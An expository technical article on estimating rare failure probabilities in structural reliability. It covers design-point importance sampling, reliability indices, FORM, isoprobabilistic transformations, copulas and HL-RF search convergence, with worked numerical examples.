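# Design-point importance sampling: estimating rare failures with methods from structural reliability engineering

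## What is estimated, and why plain simulation is too slow

Design-point importance sampling estimates the probability of a failure so rare that ordinary simulation hardly ever produces one. It comes from structural reliability, the branch of engineering that treats the strength of a structure and the loads on it as random quantities and calculates the chance that load exceeds strength. The analyst looks for the most likely combination of inputs that makes the system fail, then runs simulations with inputs near that combination. Failures occur far more often in these simulations than they would in service, so the analyst reweights the results to correct for the difference. The method applies to any system that a computer can simulate and classify as safe or failed, such as a car's automatic brakes.

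### Inputs, limit state and failure probability

The calculation starts from a list of uncertain inputs, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and a joint probability density f(x), which describes how each input varies and how the inputs vary together. *Structural Reliability Methods* (Ditlevsen and Madsen, 2005), a standard textbook, allows an input to be either random or "incompletely known", so f may express an engineer's judgement as well as measured scatter. Every probability below depends on the f that the analyst has assumed.

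A limit state function g(x) separates safety from failure. It is positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it fails. The inputs with g(x) = 0 form the limit state surface, and those with g(x) ≤ 0 form the failure region. The failure probability pf is the total probability in that region:

pf = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

For example, a steel bar with strength R and load S, both in kilonewtons, has g = R − S. If R and S are independent normal variables with means 400 and 160 and standard deviations 30 and 40, then R − S is normal with mean 240 and standard deviation √(30² + 40²) = 50. Zero lies 4.8 standard deviations below the mean, so pf = Φ(−4.8), or about 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, falls below z.

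In a driving example, a car is closing on the one ahead. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second leaves 3 seconds. An analyst might count an encounter as failed if this time ever drops to 1.5 seconds, and set g equal to the smallest time to collision during the encounter minus 1.5. The inputs could be the initial gap, the two speeds, how hard the leading driver brakes and how long the automatic brake takes to respond. No formula gives g here, so the analyst must simulate the whole encounter to get one value.

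The bar has an exact answer because g is linear and the inputs are normal. In most problems, the analyst has to run a simulation at each point to find out whether it lies in the failure region. Running simulations on a grid of points quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten values per input, five inputs require 100,000 runs and twenty require 10²⁰.

### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

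Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws N independent input vectors from f, runs the model on each, and takes the fraction that fail as the estimate of pf. Let I(x) equal 1 when g(x) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. Then I has mean pf and variance pf(1 − pf), and averaging N independent values divides the variance by N. Dividing by pf² gives the square of the coefficient of variation δ, which is the standard deviation of the estimate relative to its mean:

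δ² = (1 − pf) / (N · pf).

For a pf of one in a million and a δ of 10%, N is about 100 million. Cheng, Papaioannou and Straub (2024) point out in *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* that a pf near 10⁻ᵏ generally takes about 10ᵏ⁺² runs at the same δ. This is because a δ of 10% requires about a hundred observed failures, and a failure occurs on average about once every 10ᵏ runs. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs required.

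| pf | Runs for δ = 10% | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | about 10,000 | under 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 100 million | 3.2 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 10 billion | 317 years |

The steel bar would take about 126 million runs. Brute force is sometimes an option, since a thousand processors could finish a hundred million one-second runs in little over a day. But with a structural model that takes ten minutes per run, they would need almost two years. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because after a million runs at a pf of one in a million, there is still a 37% chance of having seen no failures.

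Ditlevsen and Madsen write that this kind of simulation "functions very badly" for structures. They also object to calling Monte Carlo results exact, because the computer generates its random numbers with a deterministic formula that may not be good enough for the problem.

Plain Monte Carlo has the advantage that its formula for δ does not involve the number of inputs or the shape of the failure region. Rashki, Faes and colleagues stress in *Asymptotic Subset Simulation* that it also needs no assumption about the limit state function, whereas the faster methods all need some assumption and can give wrong results where it does not hold. Any saving in runs has to come from information about where the failures lie, which may be wrong.

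### Sampling from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws the inputs from another density, h, chosen to produce more failures, and gives each draw the weight f(x)/h(x). The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/h(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from h.

It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is pf. Two lines show this:

E[p̂] = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/h(x)] h(x) dx  
= ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = pf.

The h cancels, provided that h is positive wherever failure is possible under f. The choice of h does affect the variance:

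Var[p̂] = (1/N) { ∫ I(x) f(x)²/h(x) dx − pf² }.

A good h therefore keeps f/h nearly constant over the failure region and puts few draws outside it. The perfect choice is h = I·f/pf, which is f restricted to the failure region and rescaled. Every draw then fails and carries the weight pf, so the variance is zero. Cheng and colleagues note that writing down this density requires pf, which is what the analyst wants to find. Practical methods try to approximate the density instead.

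For the steel bar, suppose the analyst keeps both standard deviations but moves both means to 313.6 kilonewtons. About half the draws now fail. The weights correct for this oversampling of failures, and a draw exactly at the new centre has a weight of about 0.00001. About 550 runs then give the same accuracy as 126 million runs of plain Monte Carlo.

A choice of h is bad if h is very small somewhere in the failure region where f is not. Draws from that part are rare but have enormous weights, and until one occurs the estimate is usually too low. For example, suppose a system has a single standard normal input and fails when it is above +4.8 or below −4.8. An analyst who knows only of the upper failures and samples around +4.8 will reach the lower ones less than once in 10²¹ draws, so the estimate settles at half the true pf. Worse, the coefficient of variation computed from the sample looks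 excellent, because the sample contains none of the lower failures.

### Standard normal space and the design point

The figure of 313.6 came from a geometric argument, and the geometry is simplest in standard normal space, where the coordinates u are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If the original inputs are independent, each can be converted separately by replacing its value with the standard normal value that has the same probability below it. Dependent inputs need a more elaborate transformation. The conversion preserves the probability of the failure region but generally changes its shape.

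In these coordinates the density is (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−|u|²/2), which depends only on the distance |u| from the origin. With two inputs, its graph is a round hill with its peak at the origin and circular contour lines. The failure region lies some distance from the origin, where the density is lower. If a small circle centered on the origin grows until it first touches the failure region, the point of contact is the design point u*. This is the failure point nearest the origin, also called the most probable failure point. Its distance from the origin is the reliability index β.

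For the bar, u₁ = (R − 400)/30 and u₂ = (S − 160)/40, and the limit state surface becomes the straight line 240 + 30u₁ − 40u₂ = 0. The point on this line nearest the origin is (−2.88, 3.84), at a distance of 4.8. In the original units, strength and load are both 313.6 at this point. The bar is weak and the load is heavy, but neither is as extreme as it would have to be to cause failure alone.

The design point matters because the density drops fast beyond it. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2022) describes the premise that density falls away from the design point both along the boundary and into the failure region, so a small neighbourhood of that point holds most of pf. One unit deeper into failure from the bar's design point, the density is 200 times lower. Vořechovský also cautions that the design point has the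 highest density among failure points in standard normal space, but need not be the most likely failure in the original units because the transformation stretches the axes unevenly.

### From Freudenthal to the first design-point samplers

Accounts of the field usually begin with Alfred Freudenthal's *The Safety of Structures* (1947). In *The Analysis of Structural Safety* (1966), Freudenthal, Garrelts and Shinozuka summarised a professional committee's work on treating load and strength as random variables and failure probability as a measure of safety. According to Ditlevsen and Madsen, practice lagged behind because full probability models were too hard to compute and because many engineers accepted only observed frequencies as probabilities, which left no place for judgement.

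C. Allin Cornell's 1969 proposal for a structural code required only means and standard deviations. His index was the mean of g divided by its standard deviation, which is 4.8 for the bar. For nonlinear problems, the index could change when the same failure condition was written in another form. A. M. Hasofer and Niels Lind fixed this in 1974 by measuring the distance to the limit state surface. In 1978 Rüdiger Rackwitz and Bernd Fiessler extended the calculation to use the full shapes of the input distributions, and their iterative search for the design point is still used.

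Alf Harbitz and Masanobu Shinozuka introduced importance sampling to structural reliability in papers published in 1983. Shinozuka's *Basic Analysis of Structural Safety* (1983) recommended Monte Carlo techniques as a practical alternative to other ways of computing limit state probabilities. By 1986 Ulrike Bourgund and Christian Bucher had written a user's manual at Innsbruck for an "importance sampling procedure using design points", or ISPUD, which Au and Beck (1999) cite in *A new adaptive importance sampling scheme for reliability calculations*. In 1988 Michael Hohenbichler and Rackwitz used sampling to improve estimates that already allowed for a curved boundary. Vořechovský emphasizes that sampling, unlike the older approximations, estimates the error as well as the probability.

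Engineers still disagree about how central the design point should be. In the 2000s research turned to refined Monte Carlo schemes because the analytic approximations were inefficient for problems with many inputs. Breitung argues in *Failure Probability Estimation, a Short History* that this was a detour, since the newer schemes end up sampling near the design points anyway and it is better to start there. Cheng and colleagues report that simulation methods are generally preferred for complex systems because they are robust. Breitung's argument is asymptotic, so it is strongest for very rare failures. In practice, its strength also depends on whether the analyst can find all the design points that matter.

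### The procedure in order

The first five steps use numbers from *An illustrated example of a FORM probability estimate*, a small example from the software library OpenTURNS. The example has two independent inputs, an exponential x₁ with mean 1 and a standard normal x₂. The system fails when their product reaches 10.

1. State the failure condition. Choose the inputs and their joint distribution, and write g so that it is positive when the system is safe. Here g = 10 − x₁x₂.
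2. Transform the inputs to standard normal space. A draw of x₁ = 2.27 has probability 0.896 below it and becomes u₁ = 1.26. The other input is already standard normal and stays as it is.
3. Find the design point by minimising |u| subject to g ≤ 0. The search ends at (2.41, 2.07), a distance β = 3.18 from the origin. In the original units this is (4.84, 2.07), close to but not quite the likeliest failure there, which is (4.64, 2.15).
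4. Check the search. An optimiser can stop at a point that is nearest only locally, and a second design point may lie elsewhere, so the analyst should repeat the search from other starting points.
5. Make a first estimate without sampling. The first-order reliability method, FORM, replaces the limit state surface by a flat one at the design point and gives Φ(−3.18), or about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. The second-order method, SORM, corrects this for curvature.
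6. Sample around the design point and reweight. A common choice for h, and the one in *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), is a standard normal density with its centre moved to the design point that FORM has found.
7. Judge the number. Compute the coefficient of variation and compare the sampling estimate with those from FORM and SORM. Then ask how far pf would move under other plausible input distributions, since more sampling cannot correct a wrong f.

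## Measuring the distance to failure, and the space to measure it in

Cornell's index, the mean of g divided by its standard deviation, gives the number of standard deviations between average behaviour and failure. When g is linear, both quantities follow exactly from the means, standard deviations and correlations of the inputs. For a nonlinear g, engineers replaced the function with its tangent at the mean values μ. If ∇g is the vector of partial derivatives of g at μ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the index becomes

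β_C = g(μ) / √(∇gᵀ Σ ∇g).

Means and covariances are often all that the data can support, but the formula gives different answers for different ways of writing g.

### One failure condition, five answers

Suppose a bar's strength R and load S are independent and normally distributed. R has a mean of 200 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN, while S has a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 30 kN. The bar fails when R ≤ S. For positive R and S, this condition is equivalent to R − S ≤ 0, R/S − 1 ≤ 0 and ln(R/S) ≤ 0.

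At the means, the ratio form R/S − 1 equals 1. Its slope is 1/100 = 0.01 with respect to R and −200/100² = −0.02 with respect to S. The linearised standard deviation is √((0.01 × 20)² + (0.02 × 30)²) = 0.632, so the index is 1/0.632 = 1.58. The same calculation for other forms gives very different results.

| Form of g | Value at the means | Linearised standard deviation | Index | Φ(−index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
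| 1 − S/R | 0.5 | 0.158 | 3.16 | 0.0008 |
| R − S | 100 | 36.1 | 2.77 | 0.0028 |
| ln(R/S) | 0.693 | 0.316 | 2.19 | 0.014 |
| R/S − 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 1.58 | 0.057 |
| (R − S)³ | 1,000,000 | 1,081,665 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The cube in the last row comes from Ditlevsen and Madsen, who show that cubing any g divides its index by exactly three. They add that the factor of three remains however small the scatter in the inputs, so linearisation error cannot be the whole explanation. Exact moments would not fix the ratio form either, because a normal load S can come arbitrarily close to zero, so R/S has no finite mean.

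Other examples show the same discrepancy as the bar. *The Basic Reliability Problem* (Haukaas, 2024) gives correlated strengths and loads for which R − S yields an index of 1.15 and ln(R/S) yields 0.92. *Topics in Structural Reliability* (Song) compares x₁² + 3x₂ with 1 + 3x₂/x₁², which have the same sign whenever x₁ is not zero. Their indices are 1.81 and 2.62, and the corresponding failure probabilities differ by a factor of eight.

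Ditlevsen and Madsen explain that the flaw did little harm in the early applications, which compared similar designs using a single agreed formula. It mattered once people wanted to compare different kinds of structure. Der Kiureghian writes in *Structural and System Reliability* that Alfredo Ang and Cornell acknowledged the problem in the discussion at the end of their 1974 paper on the method, by which time a solution had already been published.

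### Distance to the surface itself

Hasofer and Lind (1974) solved this problem in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* by measuring the distance from the mean point to the line R = S, in coordinates where one unit equals one standard deviation in every direction. All five functions in the table are zero on this line, so the distance does not depend on which function the engineer chose.

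For the bar, the new coordinates are u₁ = (R − 200)/20 and u₂ = (S − 100)/30. Substituting R = 200 + 20u₁ and S = 100 + 30u₂ into R = S gives the line

100 + 20u₁ − 30u₂ = 0.

The failure line's distance from the origin is β = 100/√(20² + 30²) = 2.77. The direction vector α, which points from the origin to the nearest point on the line, is (−0.555, 0.832). Multiplying it by β gives the design point u* = (−1.54, 2.31), and converting back gives R = 200 − 30.8 = 169.2 and S = 100 + 69.2 = 169.2. The most likely failure combines a strength about one and a half standard deviations below its mean with a load more than two standard deviations above its own. The load is further from its mean because it varies more.

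The table also shows that Cornell's older method went wrong by taking the tangent to g at the mean, which may be far from failure. At the design point, R/S − 1 has slopes of 1/169.2 and −1/169.2, so its tangent there is (R − S)/169.2. This tangent has mean 0.591 and standard deviation 0.213, and their ratio is again 2.77. The logarithm has the same tangent. The distance to the cube's zero line is also 2.77. But the cube has zero slope everywhere on the surface, so it has no useful tangent there, and a search that follows slopes would have trouble with it.

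Correlated inputs need one more step. Haukaas's example has mean strength 30, mean load 20, standard deviations 5 and 10, and a correlation of 0.5. The first coordinate is u₁ = (R − 30)/5. For the second, the analyst standardises the load, subtracts the part that u₁ predicts and rescales the remainder to unit variance:

u₂ = [(S − 20)/10 − 0.5u₁] / √(1 − 0.5²).

In these coordinates R − S = 10 − 8.66u₂. u₁ drops out because a stronger bar in this example also tends to carry a heavier load, and the two effects cancel. The surface is the line u₂ = 1.15, which is 1.15 from the origin. For more inputs, the Cholesky factorisation of the covariance matrix performs the same subtraction one variable at a time. Other factorisations only rotate the surface about the origin, which leaves the distance unchanged.

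A badly designed structure can fail even when its variables take their mean values. The origin then lies in the failure region, and Song's notes give the distance β a minus sign to show this.

### When Φ(−β) is exact

Hasofer and Lind's distance can be computed from means and covariances alone, but converting it to a probability also requires the distributions of the inputs. If the inputs are jointly normal, the coordinates u are independent standard normal variables, so the projection of u onto any fixed direction is also standard normal. If the failure surface is flat and lies at distance β from the origin, failure occurs when the projection of u onto α is β or more, which has probability exactly Φ(−β). For the bar this is Φ(−2.77), about 0.0028, or one failure in 360.

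FORM applies the same formula to any surface, treating it as flat. Meinen and Steenbergen (2025), in *Application of the Rosenblatt transformation in First-Order System Reliability approximations*, state the usual condition for an exact result, which is a linear limit state function with independent normal inputs. More generally, the surface has to be flat in standard normal space. A nonlinear g can meet this condition, as ln(R/S) does here.

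The error is often small on mildly curved surfaces. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, report extremely good accuracy on test cases with known exact solutions. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI*, ran FORM code written by ChatGPT on the surface x₁² + x₂³ = 50 with two correlated normal inputs. FORM gave a failure probability of 0.00307, and ten million plain Monte Carlo runs gave 0.00287.

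However, β doesn't depend on the shape of the surface away from the design point. Suppose a system is safe only inside a sphere of radius 3 around the origin. The distance to failure is 3 in every direction, so the estimate from β is Φ(−3), or 0.00135. The true failure probability is 0.011 with two inputs and 0.53 with ten. Ditlevsen and Madsen describe a more realistic case, a structure of uncertain strength that has to survive a series of random loads. The distance to failure stays at 5 however many loads there are, because each load alone is equally unlikely to cause collapse, but the actual reliability falls with every additional load.

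They therefore define a second index directly from the failure probability:

β_gen = −Φ⁻¹(pf).

This generalised index is the distance at which a flat surface would produce the same pf. In the repeated-load example, it drops from 5 for a single load to about 2.9 for ten thousand, as pf rises from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.002. The two indices agree for a flat surface. In the OpenTURNS example with x₁x₂ = 10, the surface curves away from the origin. The distance is 3.18, but numerical integration gives a pf of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ and so a generalised index of 3.27. A published β can be either index. Only the generalised index converts back to pf without error, but the analyst must already know pf to compute it.

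### Inputs that are not normal

For an independent input with continuous distribution function F, the conversion to a standard normal coordinate is

u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), with inverse x = F⁻¹(Φ(u)).

The analyst needs the inverse just as much, because searches and samplers work in u while the simulator expects strengths, speeds and loads.

If the bar's strength and load are lognormal, with the same means and standard deviations as before, then ln R and ln S are normal. The line R = S becomes ln R = ln S, which is still straight in standard normal space, so FORM remains exact. But β falls from 2.77 to 2.36, and pf rises from 0.0028 to 0.0092. The design point moves to R = S = 184.5. The lognormal load has a longer upper tail, so a load high enough to break a nearly average bar is more likely than before.

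Data rarely show which tail is right. In an example by Ditlevsen and Madsen, two engineers use the same load measurements to design a steel cable for a reliability index of 4.75. One fits a normal distribution to the load and the other a lognormal, and statistical tests reject neither choice. When the standard deviation of the load is 30% of its mean, the engineer who chose the normal distribution specifies a cable 63% as strong as the other's. Ditlevsen and Madsen conclude that design codes should prescribe distribution types for common inputs, so that designs do not depend on individual taste.

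Sometimes the analyst knows an input's moments but not its distribution. Steven Winterstein's approximation writes the input x as a cubic polynomial in a standard normal variable, with coefficients chosen to match the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. Ditlevsen and Madsen test it on an exponential variable with mean 1 and find a very good fit except near zero. The polynomial produces practically no values below 0.076, where about 7% of the true distribution lies. This gap would matter if small values of that input caused failure.

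### Rosenblatt's chain of conditional distributions

Converting each input separately preserves any dependence between them. Murray Rosenblatt's transformation removes it by conditioning each input on the ones before it.

1. Convert the first input with its own distribution: u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)).
2. Take the distribution of the second input given the value of the first: u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(x₂ | x₁)).
3. Condition the third on the first two, and continue until the last input, which is conditional on all the others: uₙ = Φ⁻¹(Fₙ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)).

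In step 2, the probability F₂(X₂ | x₁) is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of x₁, so u₂ has the same standard normal distribution for every value of u₁, and the two are independent. The same reasoning applies to the later steps. To convert back to the original variables, the analyst recovers x₁ from u₁, uses it to select the conditional distribution for x₂, recovers x₂ from u₂, and continues through the remaining variables in order.

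The method works for any kind of dependence between continuous inputs, as OpenTURNS's *Rosenblatt Transformation* notes, but the analyst must know the complete joint distribution. Meinen and Steenbergen add that the conditional distributions often have no formula and require numerical integration.

Ditlevsen and Madsen work through a case that does have formulas. Two positive inputs have the joint density (x + y + xy)·exp(−(x + y + xy)). Each alone is exponential with mean 1, and their correlation is about −0.40. Starting with x, the transformation is

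u₁ = Φ⁻¹(1 − e⁻ˣ),
u₂ = Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 + y)·e^(−(1+x)y)).

For the point x = 3, y = 1, this gives (1.65, 1.79), at a distance of 2.43 from the origin. Starting with y instead swaps the roles of x and y in the formulas and gives coordinates of 0.34 for y and 2.33 for x, at a distance of 2.35. The same physical state therefore has two different distances from the origin, depending only on the order of the variables. Ditlevsen and Madsen also map a straight limit state line through both versions and get two different curves, neither close to straight.

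The true failure probability is the same for every order, since each version of the transformation preserves probability. FORM's estimate can change with the order because the failure surface bends differently. There are n! possible orders for n inputs, or more than 3.6 million for ten.

How much the order matters depends on the copula, the joint distribution of the probabilities F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ). A copula describes how the inputs depend on each other, separately from how each one varies. Jointly normal inputs have a Gaussian copula, and other inputs can have one too. Dutfoy and Lebrun (2009), in *Do Rosenblatt and Nataf isoprobabilistic transformations really differ?*, proved that with a Gaussian copula the order changes only the importance factors, which rank the inputs by influence, because a new order just rotates standard normal space.

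Meinen and Steenbergen tried both orders on two exponential inputs with means 1 and 1/3, where failure means 8x₁ + 2x₂ < 1. With a Gaussian copula and a linear correlation of 0.5, FORM estimated a failure probability of 0.098 in both orders. With a Frank copula set to the same correlation, FORM gave 0.102 in one order and 0.114 in the other, while plain Monte Carlo gave 0.087. Both FORM estimates were too high, and the difference between them was comparable to the error FORM makes anyway. In a larger set of tests on systems with up to ten components, changing the order usually shifted the estimated system failure probability by 10% to 30%.

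Mixing orders is more dangerous. In one of their tests, two identical components shared all their inputs, so they always failed together. With a Gaussian copula, using either order throughout gave a failure probability of 0.098 for the pair. When each component used a different order, the direction vectors no longer matched. The calculation therefore treated the components as partly independent, and the estimate rose to 0.133. This could easily happen when separate teams analyse different parts of a system, so they should agree on one order in advance.

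### Nataf's model and its adjusted correlations

Engineers usually know the distribution of each input and perhaps some correlations, which is too little information for Rosenblatt's method. Nataf's model supplies the rest by assuming that the variables yᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)), each computed from a single input, are jointly normal. The same linear Cholesky subtraction as before then turns the correlated y into independent u.

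The correlation between two y variables generally differs from the correlation between the original inputs, because the conversion stretches the axes. If rᵢⱼ is the known correlation and zᵢ is input i after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the adjusted correlation ρᵢⱼ has to satisfy

rᵢⱼ = ∫∫ zᵢ(yᵢ) zⱼ(yⱼ) φ₂(yᵢ, yⱼ; ρᵢⱼ) dyᵢ dyⱼ,

where φ₂ is the joint density of two standard normal variables with correlation ρᵢⱼ. In general this equation has no direct inverse. UQpy, a software library for uncertainty calculations, solves it by iteration, and Ditlevsen and Madsen list approximate formulas for common pairs of distributions. The adjusted correlation is never closer to zero than the original, and the two are equal when both inputs are normal.

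Lognormal pairs are an exception with a simple solution. If both standard deviations equal their means, a correlation of r between the inputs becomes ρ = ln(1 + r)/ln 2 between the normal variables. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.585, and a correlation of −0.5 becomes −1, the lowest possible value. Specifying r = −0.6 gives no solution because no joint distribution of two such lognormal inputs has a correlation below −0.5. With three or more inputs, each pair may have a solution while the resulting correlation matrix is impossible as a whole. Ditlevsen and Madsen therefore require a check that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

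### What a Gaussian copula hides

The classical Nataf method is valid only if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, although it was long seen as a neutral way to use correlations. Régis Lebrun and Anne Dutfoy found this by examining the method in terms of copulas, and OpenTURNS's *Generalized Nataf Transformation* gives their result. An analyst who enters a table of correlations and runs the standard software has therefore chosen a Gaussian copula, probably without noticing. In *Introduction aux copules*, Lebrun (2010) warns that handling dependence through linear correlations alone is generally a very bad idea.

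The choice of copula matters most for joint extremes. Suppose two inputs have a Gaussian copula with a normal correlation of 0.5. When one exceeds its 1-in-100 level, the probability that the other does too is 13%. At the 1-in-10,000 level this probability falls to 2.3%, and it approaches zero at more extreme levels. A Gumbel copula, which suits variables that peak together, can have the same rank correlation, so that the inputs have the same overall tendency to be high together. But its corresponding probabilities are 42% and 41%. The two models may be hard to tell apart from a thousand ordinary observations, but they differ by a factor of 18 on the probability that both inputs reach the 1-in-10,000 level.

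Rare failures often depend on this kind of coincidence. If a sea wall fails under high waves and strong wind together, a Gaussian copula could put the design point too far from the origin and make pf too small. It can also make pf too large when failure requires one input to be high and the other low. Meinen and Steenbergen write that the Gaussian copula misrepresents reality in many engineering problems and leads to significant errors. If there are enough data on joint extremes to choose a different copula, analysts can correct this by fitting that copula and using Rosenblatt's transformation.

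### Discrete inputs put steps in the surface

Both transformations assume continuous distributions, but many inputs are discrete. A weld is sound or defective, and a road is dry, wet or icy. Such an input has a step-shaped distribution function, so each of its values corresponds to an interval of u rather than a single point. If the values have cumulative probabilities P₁, P₂, …, and P₀ = 0, then value k occupies the interval from Φ⁻¹(Pₖ₋₁) to Φ⁻¹(Pₖ). The inverse conversion still works, since every u gives one value of the input. But g does not change as u moves within an interval, and it can jump at the edges.

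Suppose 1% of the bars in the R and S example have a hidden weld defect that lowers their strength by 80. A third coordinate u₃ represents the weld, which is sound below Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and defective above. In standard normal space,

g = 100 + 20u₁ − 30u₂ for u₃ ≤ 2.33,
g = 20 + 20u₁ − 30u₂ for u₃ > 2.33.

Sound bars fail at a distance of 2.77, as before. For defective bars, the line in u₁ and u₂ is only 20/36.1 = 0.55 from the origin, but a bar is defective only if u₃ passes 2.33. The combined distance is √(0.55² + 2.33²) = 2.39, so the nearest failure lies on the edge of the step. Applying FORM there gives Φ(−2.39) = 0.0084. The true value is 0.99 × 0.0028 + 0.01 × 0.29 = 0.0056. FORM's estimate is 50% too high because the failure region has a corner at that point, and a flat boundary through it counts many safe points as failures. FORM also ignores the sound bars, which account for almost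 half of all failures.

The step also causes trouble for a search that follows slopes. The slope of g with respect to u₃ is zero at the origin and everywhere else inside an interval, so the search cannot detect that the weld matters. It would move to the point at 2.77 and stop.

The order of the values matters too. Suppose a road is dry with probability 0.80, wet with 0.19 and icy with 0.01. If the analyst lists the conditions in that order, ice starts at u = 2.33. If the analyst lists wet first, then icy, then dry, ice lies between −0.88 and −0.84. The probability of ice is still 1%, but its distance from the origin has fallen from 2.33 to 0.84. For unordered categories, β therefore depends on the arbitrary order in which the analyst lists them, much as Cornell's index depended on the choice of formula.

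When there are only a few discrete combinations, the analyst can avoid the steps by solving each combination as a separate problem and weighting each result by that combination's probability. The exact 0.0056 for the bar came from two such calculations, one for sound bars and one for defective bars, each with a smooth surface and its own design point. The number of calculations doubles with every additional two-valued input, so ten such inputs require 1,024.

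## Finding the design point and checking that the search worked

In standard normal space, the design point solves a constrained minimisation:

minimise |u| subject to g(u) = 0.

If the origin is safe and the surface is smooth, g is zero at u*, and u* points in the direction of −∇g, the direction in which g falls fastest. A point that is only locally nearest also satisfies both conditions, so a search can find one and still miss a nearer failure elsewhere.

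### The HL-RF step

The standard search takes its name, HL-RF, from Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler. At the current point uₖ, the analyst computes g and its gradient and replaces the surface with a flat one:

g(uₖ) + ∇g·(u − uₖ) = 0.

The point of this plane nearest the origin lies along its normal, so it has the form t∇g for some number t. Substituting t∇g for u gives t, and with it the next point:

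uₖ₊₁ = [(∇g·uₖ − g(uₖ)) / |∇g|²] ∇g.

If g is linear, one step finds the design point. Otherwise the analyst linearises again at the new point and repeats.

The function g = 3 − u₂ + 0.1u₁² has its design point at (0, 3) and gradient (0.2u₁, −1). At the starting point (1, 0), g is 3.1 and the gradient is (0.2, −1), so the bracket equals (0.2 − 3.1)/1.04 = −2.79 and the next point is (−0.56, 2.79). The table shows the rest of this search and the same search on a more strongly curved surface, g = 3 − u₂ + 0.25u₁², which has the same design point.

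| Step | Point, with 0.1u₁² | Distance | Point, with 0.25u₁² | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (−0.56, 2.79) | 2.84 | (−1.10, 2.20) | 2.46 |
| 2 | (0.33, 2.93) | 2.95 | (1.14, 2.07) | 2.36 |
| 3 | (−0.19, 2.98) | 2.98 | (−1.15, 2.02) | 2.33 |
| Eventually | (0, 3) | 3.00 | alternates between (1.15, 2.00) and (−1.15, 2.00) | 2.31 |

The first search converges on the design point from alternating sides. The second never reaches it, although its distance settles at 2.31. Taking 2.31 as β would give a failure probability of 0.010 instead of Φ(−3) = 0.00135. The ChatGPT code that Sharma and colleagues tested would make this mistake on the second search, because it stops as soon as either the distance or the point stops changing.

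### Why full steps can cycle

The cause is the curvature κ of the surface at the design point, counted as positive where the surface bends away from the origin. At a small distance s to one side of the design point, the tangent tilts by an angle of about κs. The perpendicular from the origin to this tilted tangent is about β long, so it meets the tangent about βκs to the other side of the design point. Each full step therefore multiplies the sideways error by −βκ. With more inputs, the same rule applies separately along each principal direction of curvature.

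In the table, β is 3 and the curvatures are 0.2 and 0.5. The products of β and curvature are therefore 0.6, which shrinks the error, and 1.5, which enlarges it. On the second surface, a search only 0.1 to one side of the design point moves to 0.15 on the other side, then to 0.22, and ends in the cycle.

If the surface bends towards the origin, κ is negative and the error keeps its sign. In that case the product cannot exceed 1 in size at a genuine design point, because if it did, the surface would have points nearer the origin on either side. Divergence close to the solution therefore comes from surfaces that bend away from the origin.

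The rule also explains why some searches are slow. In the OpenTURNS example with x₁x₂ = 10, the product in the rule is about 0.82, so near the solution the search needs about 35 full steps to cut the error a thousandfold. In an example by Ditlevsen and Madsen, where the limit state is a parabola 0.136 from the mean point, the search converges to three decimal places in three steps.

HL-RF can behave worse than a simple cycle. *A new directional stability transformation method of chaos control* treats it as a dynamical system and finds bifurcation, periodic oscillation and chaos on nonlinear surfaces.

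### Shorter steps, curvature estimates and restarts

One remedy is to keep the HL-RF direction but shorten the step when necessary. Zhang and Der Kiureghian, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis*, judge each trial point with a merit function,

m(u) = ½|u|² + c|g(u)|,

which penalises both distance from the origin and distance from the surface. They prove that m falls along the HL-RF direction if c exceeds |u|/|∇g|. The algorithm tries the full step first and then shorter ones, such as a half and a quarter, until m has fallen by a sufficient amount. With this rule, the improved HL-RF converges from any start if g is differentiable, though possibly to a point that is nearest only locally.

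The rule breaks the cycle in the table. With c = 10, m equals 16 at both (1.15, 2.00) and (−1.15, 2.00), so the full step does not reduce m and the algorithm rejects it. The half step lands at (0, 2), where m is 12, and the next full step reaches (0, 3).

Song works through a less symmetrical case, g = 0.5x₁² − x₂ + 3 sin(2x₁), with two correlated inputs. The full step from the mean raises g from 7.87 to 12.68, further from failure. Half that step instead lowers g to 7.42, a small improvement that passes the merit-function test.

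Zhang and Der Kiureghian compared their algorithm with an earlier step-shortening version by Liu and Der Kiureghian, which uses the gradient in its merit function and has no such proof. The first test used a four-variable function on which the original full-step HL-RF fails. Both modified versions found β = 1.35, the new one with 7 gradients and the older one with 15. The second test was an elastic plate whose uneven stiffness they represented with 20 random variables. Both versions found β = 3.27, the new one with 4 gradients and the older one with 21. If each gradient had required 20 extra simulator runs, the new version would have used 88 runs in total and the older one 441.

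The same paper reverses the search to find a design that meets a chosen β. For the plate, a displacement limit of 0.19 cm gave a β of 3.27, and the reversed algorithm took five steps to find that a limit of 0.172 cm gives a β of 3.0. Zhang and Der Kiureghian have no convergence proof for this version.

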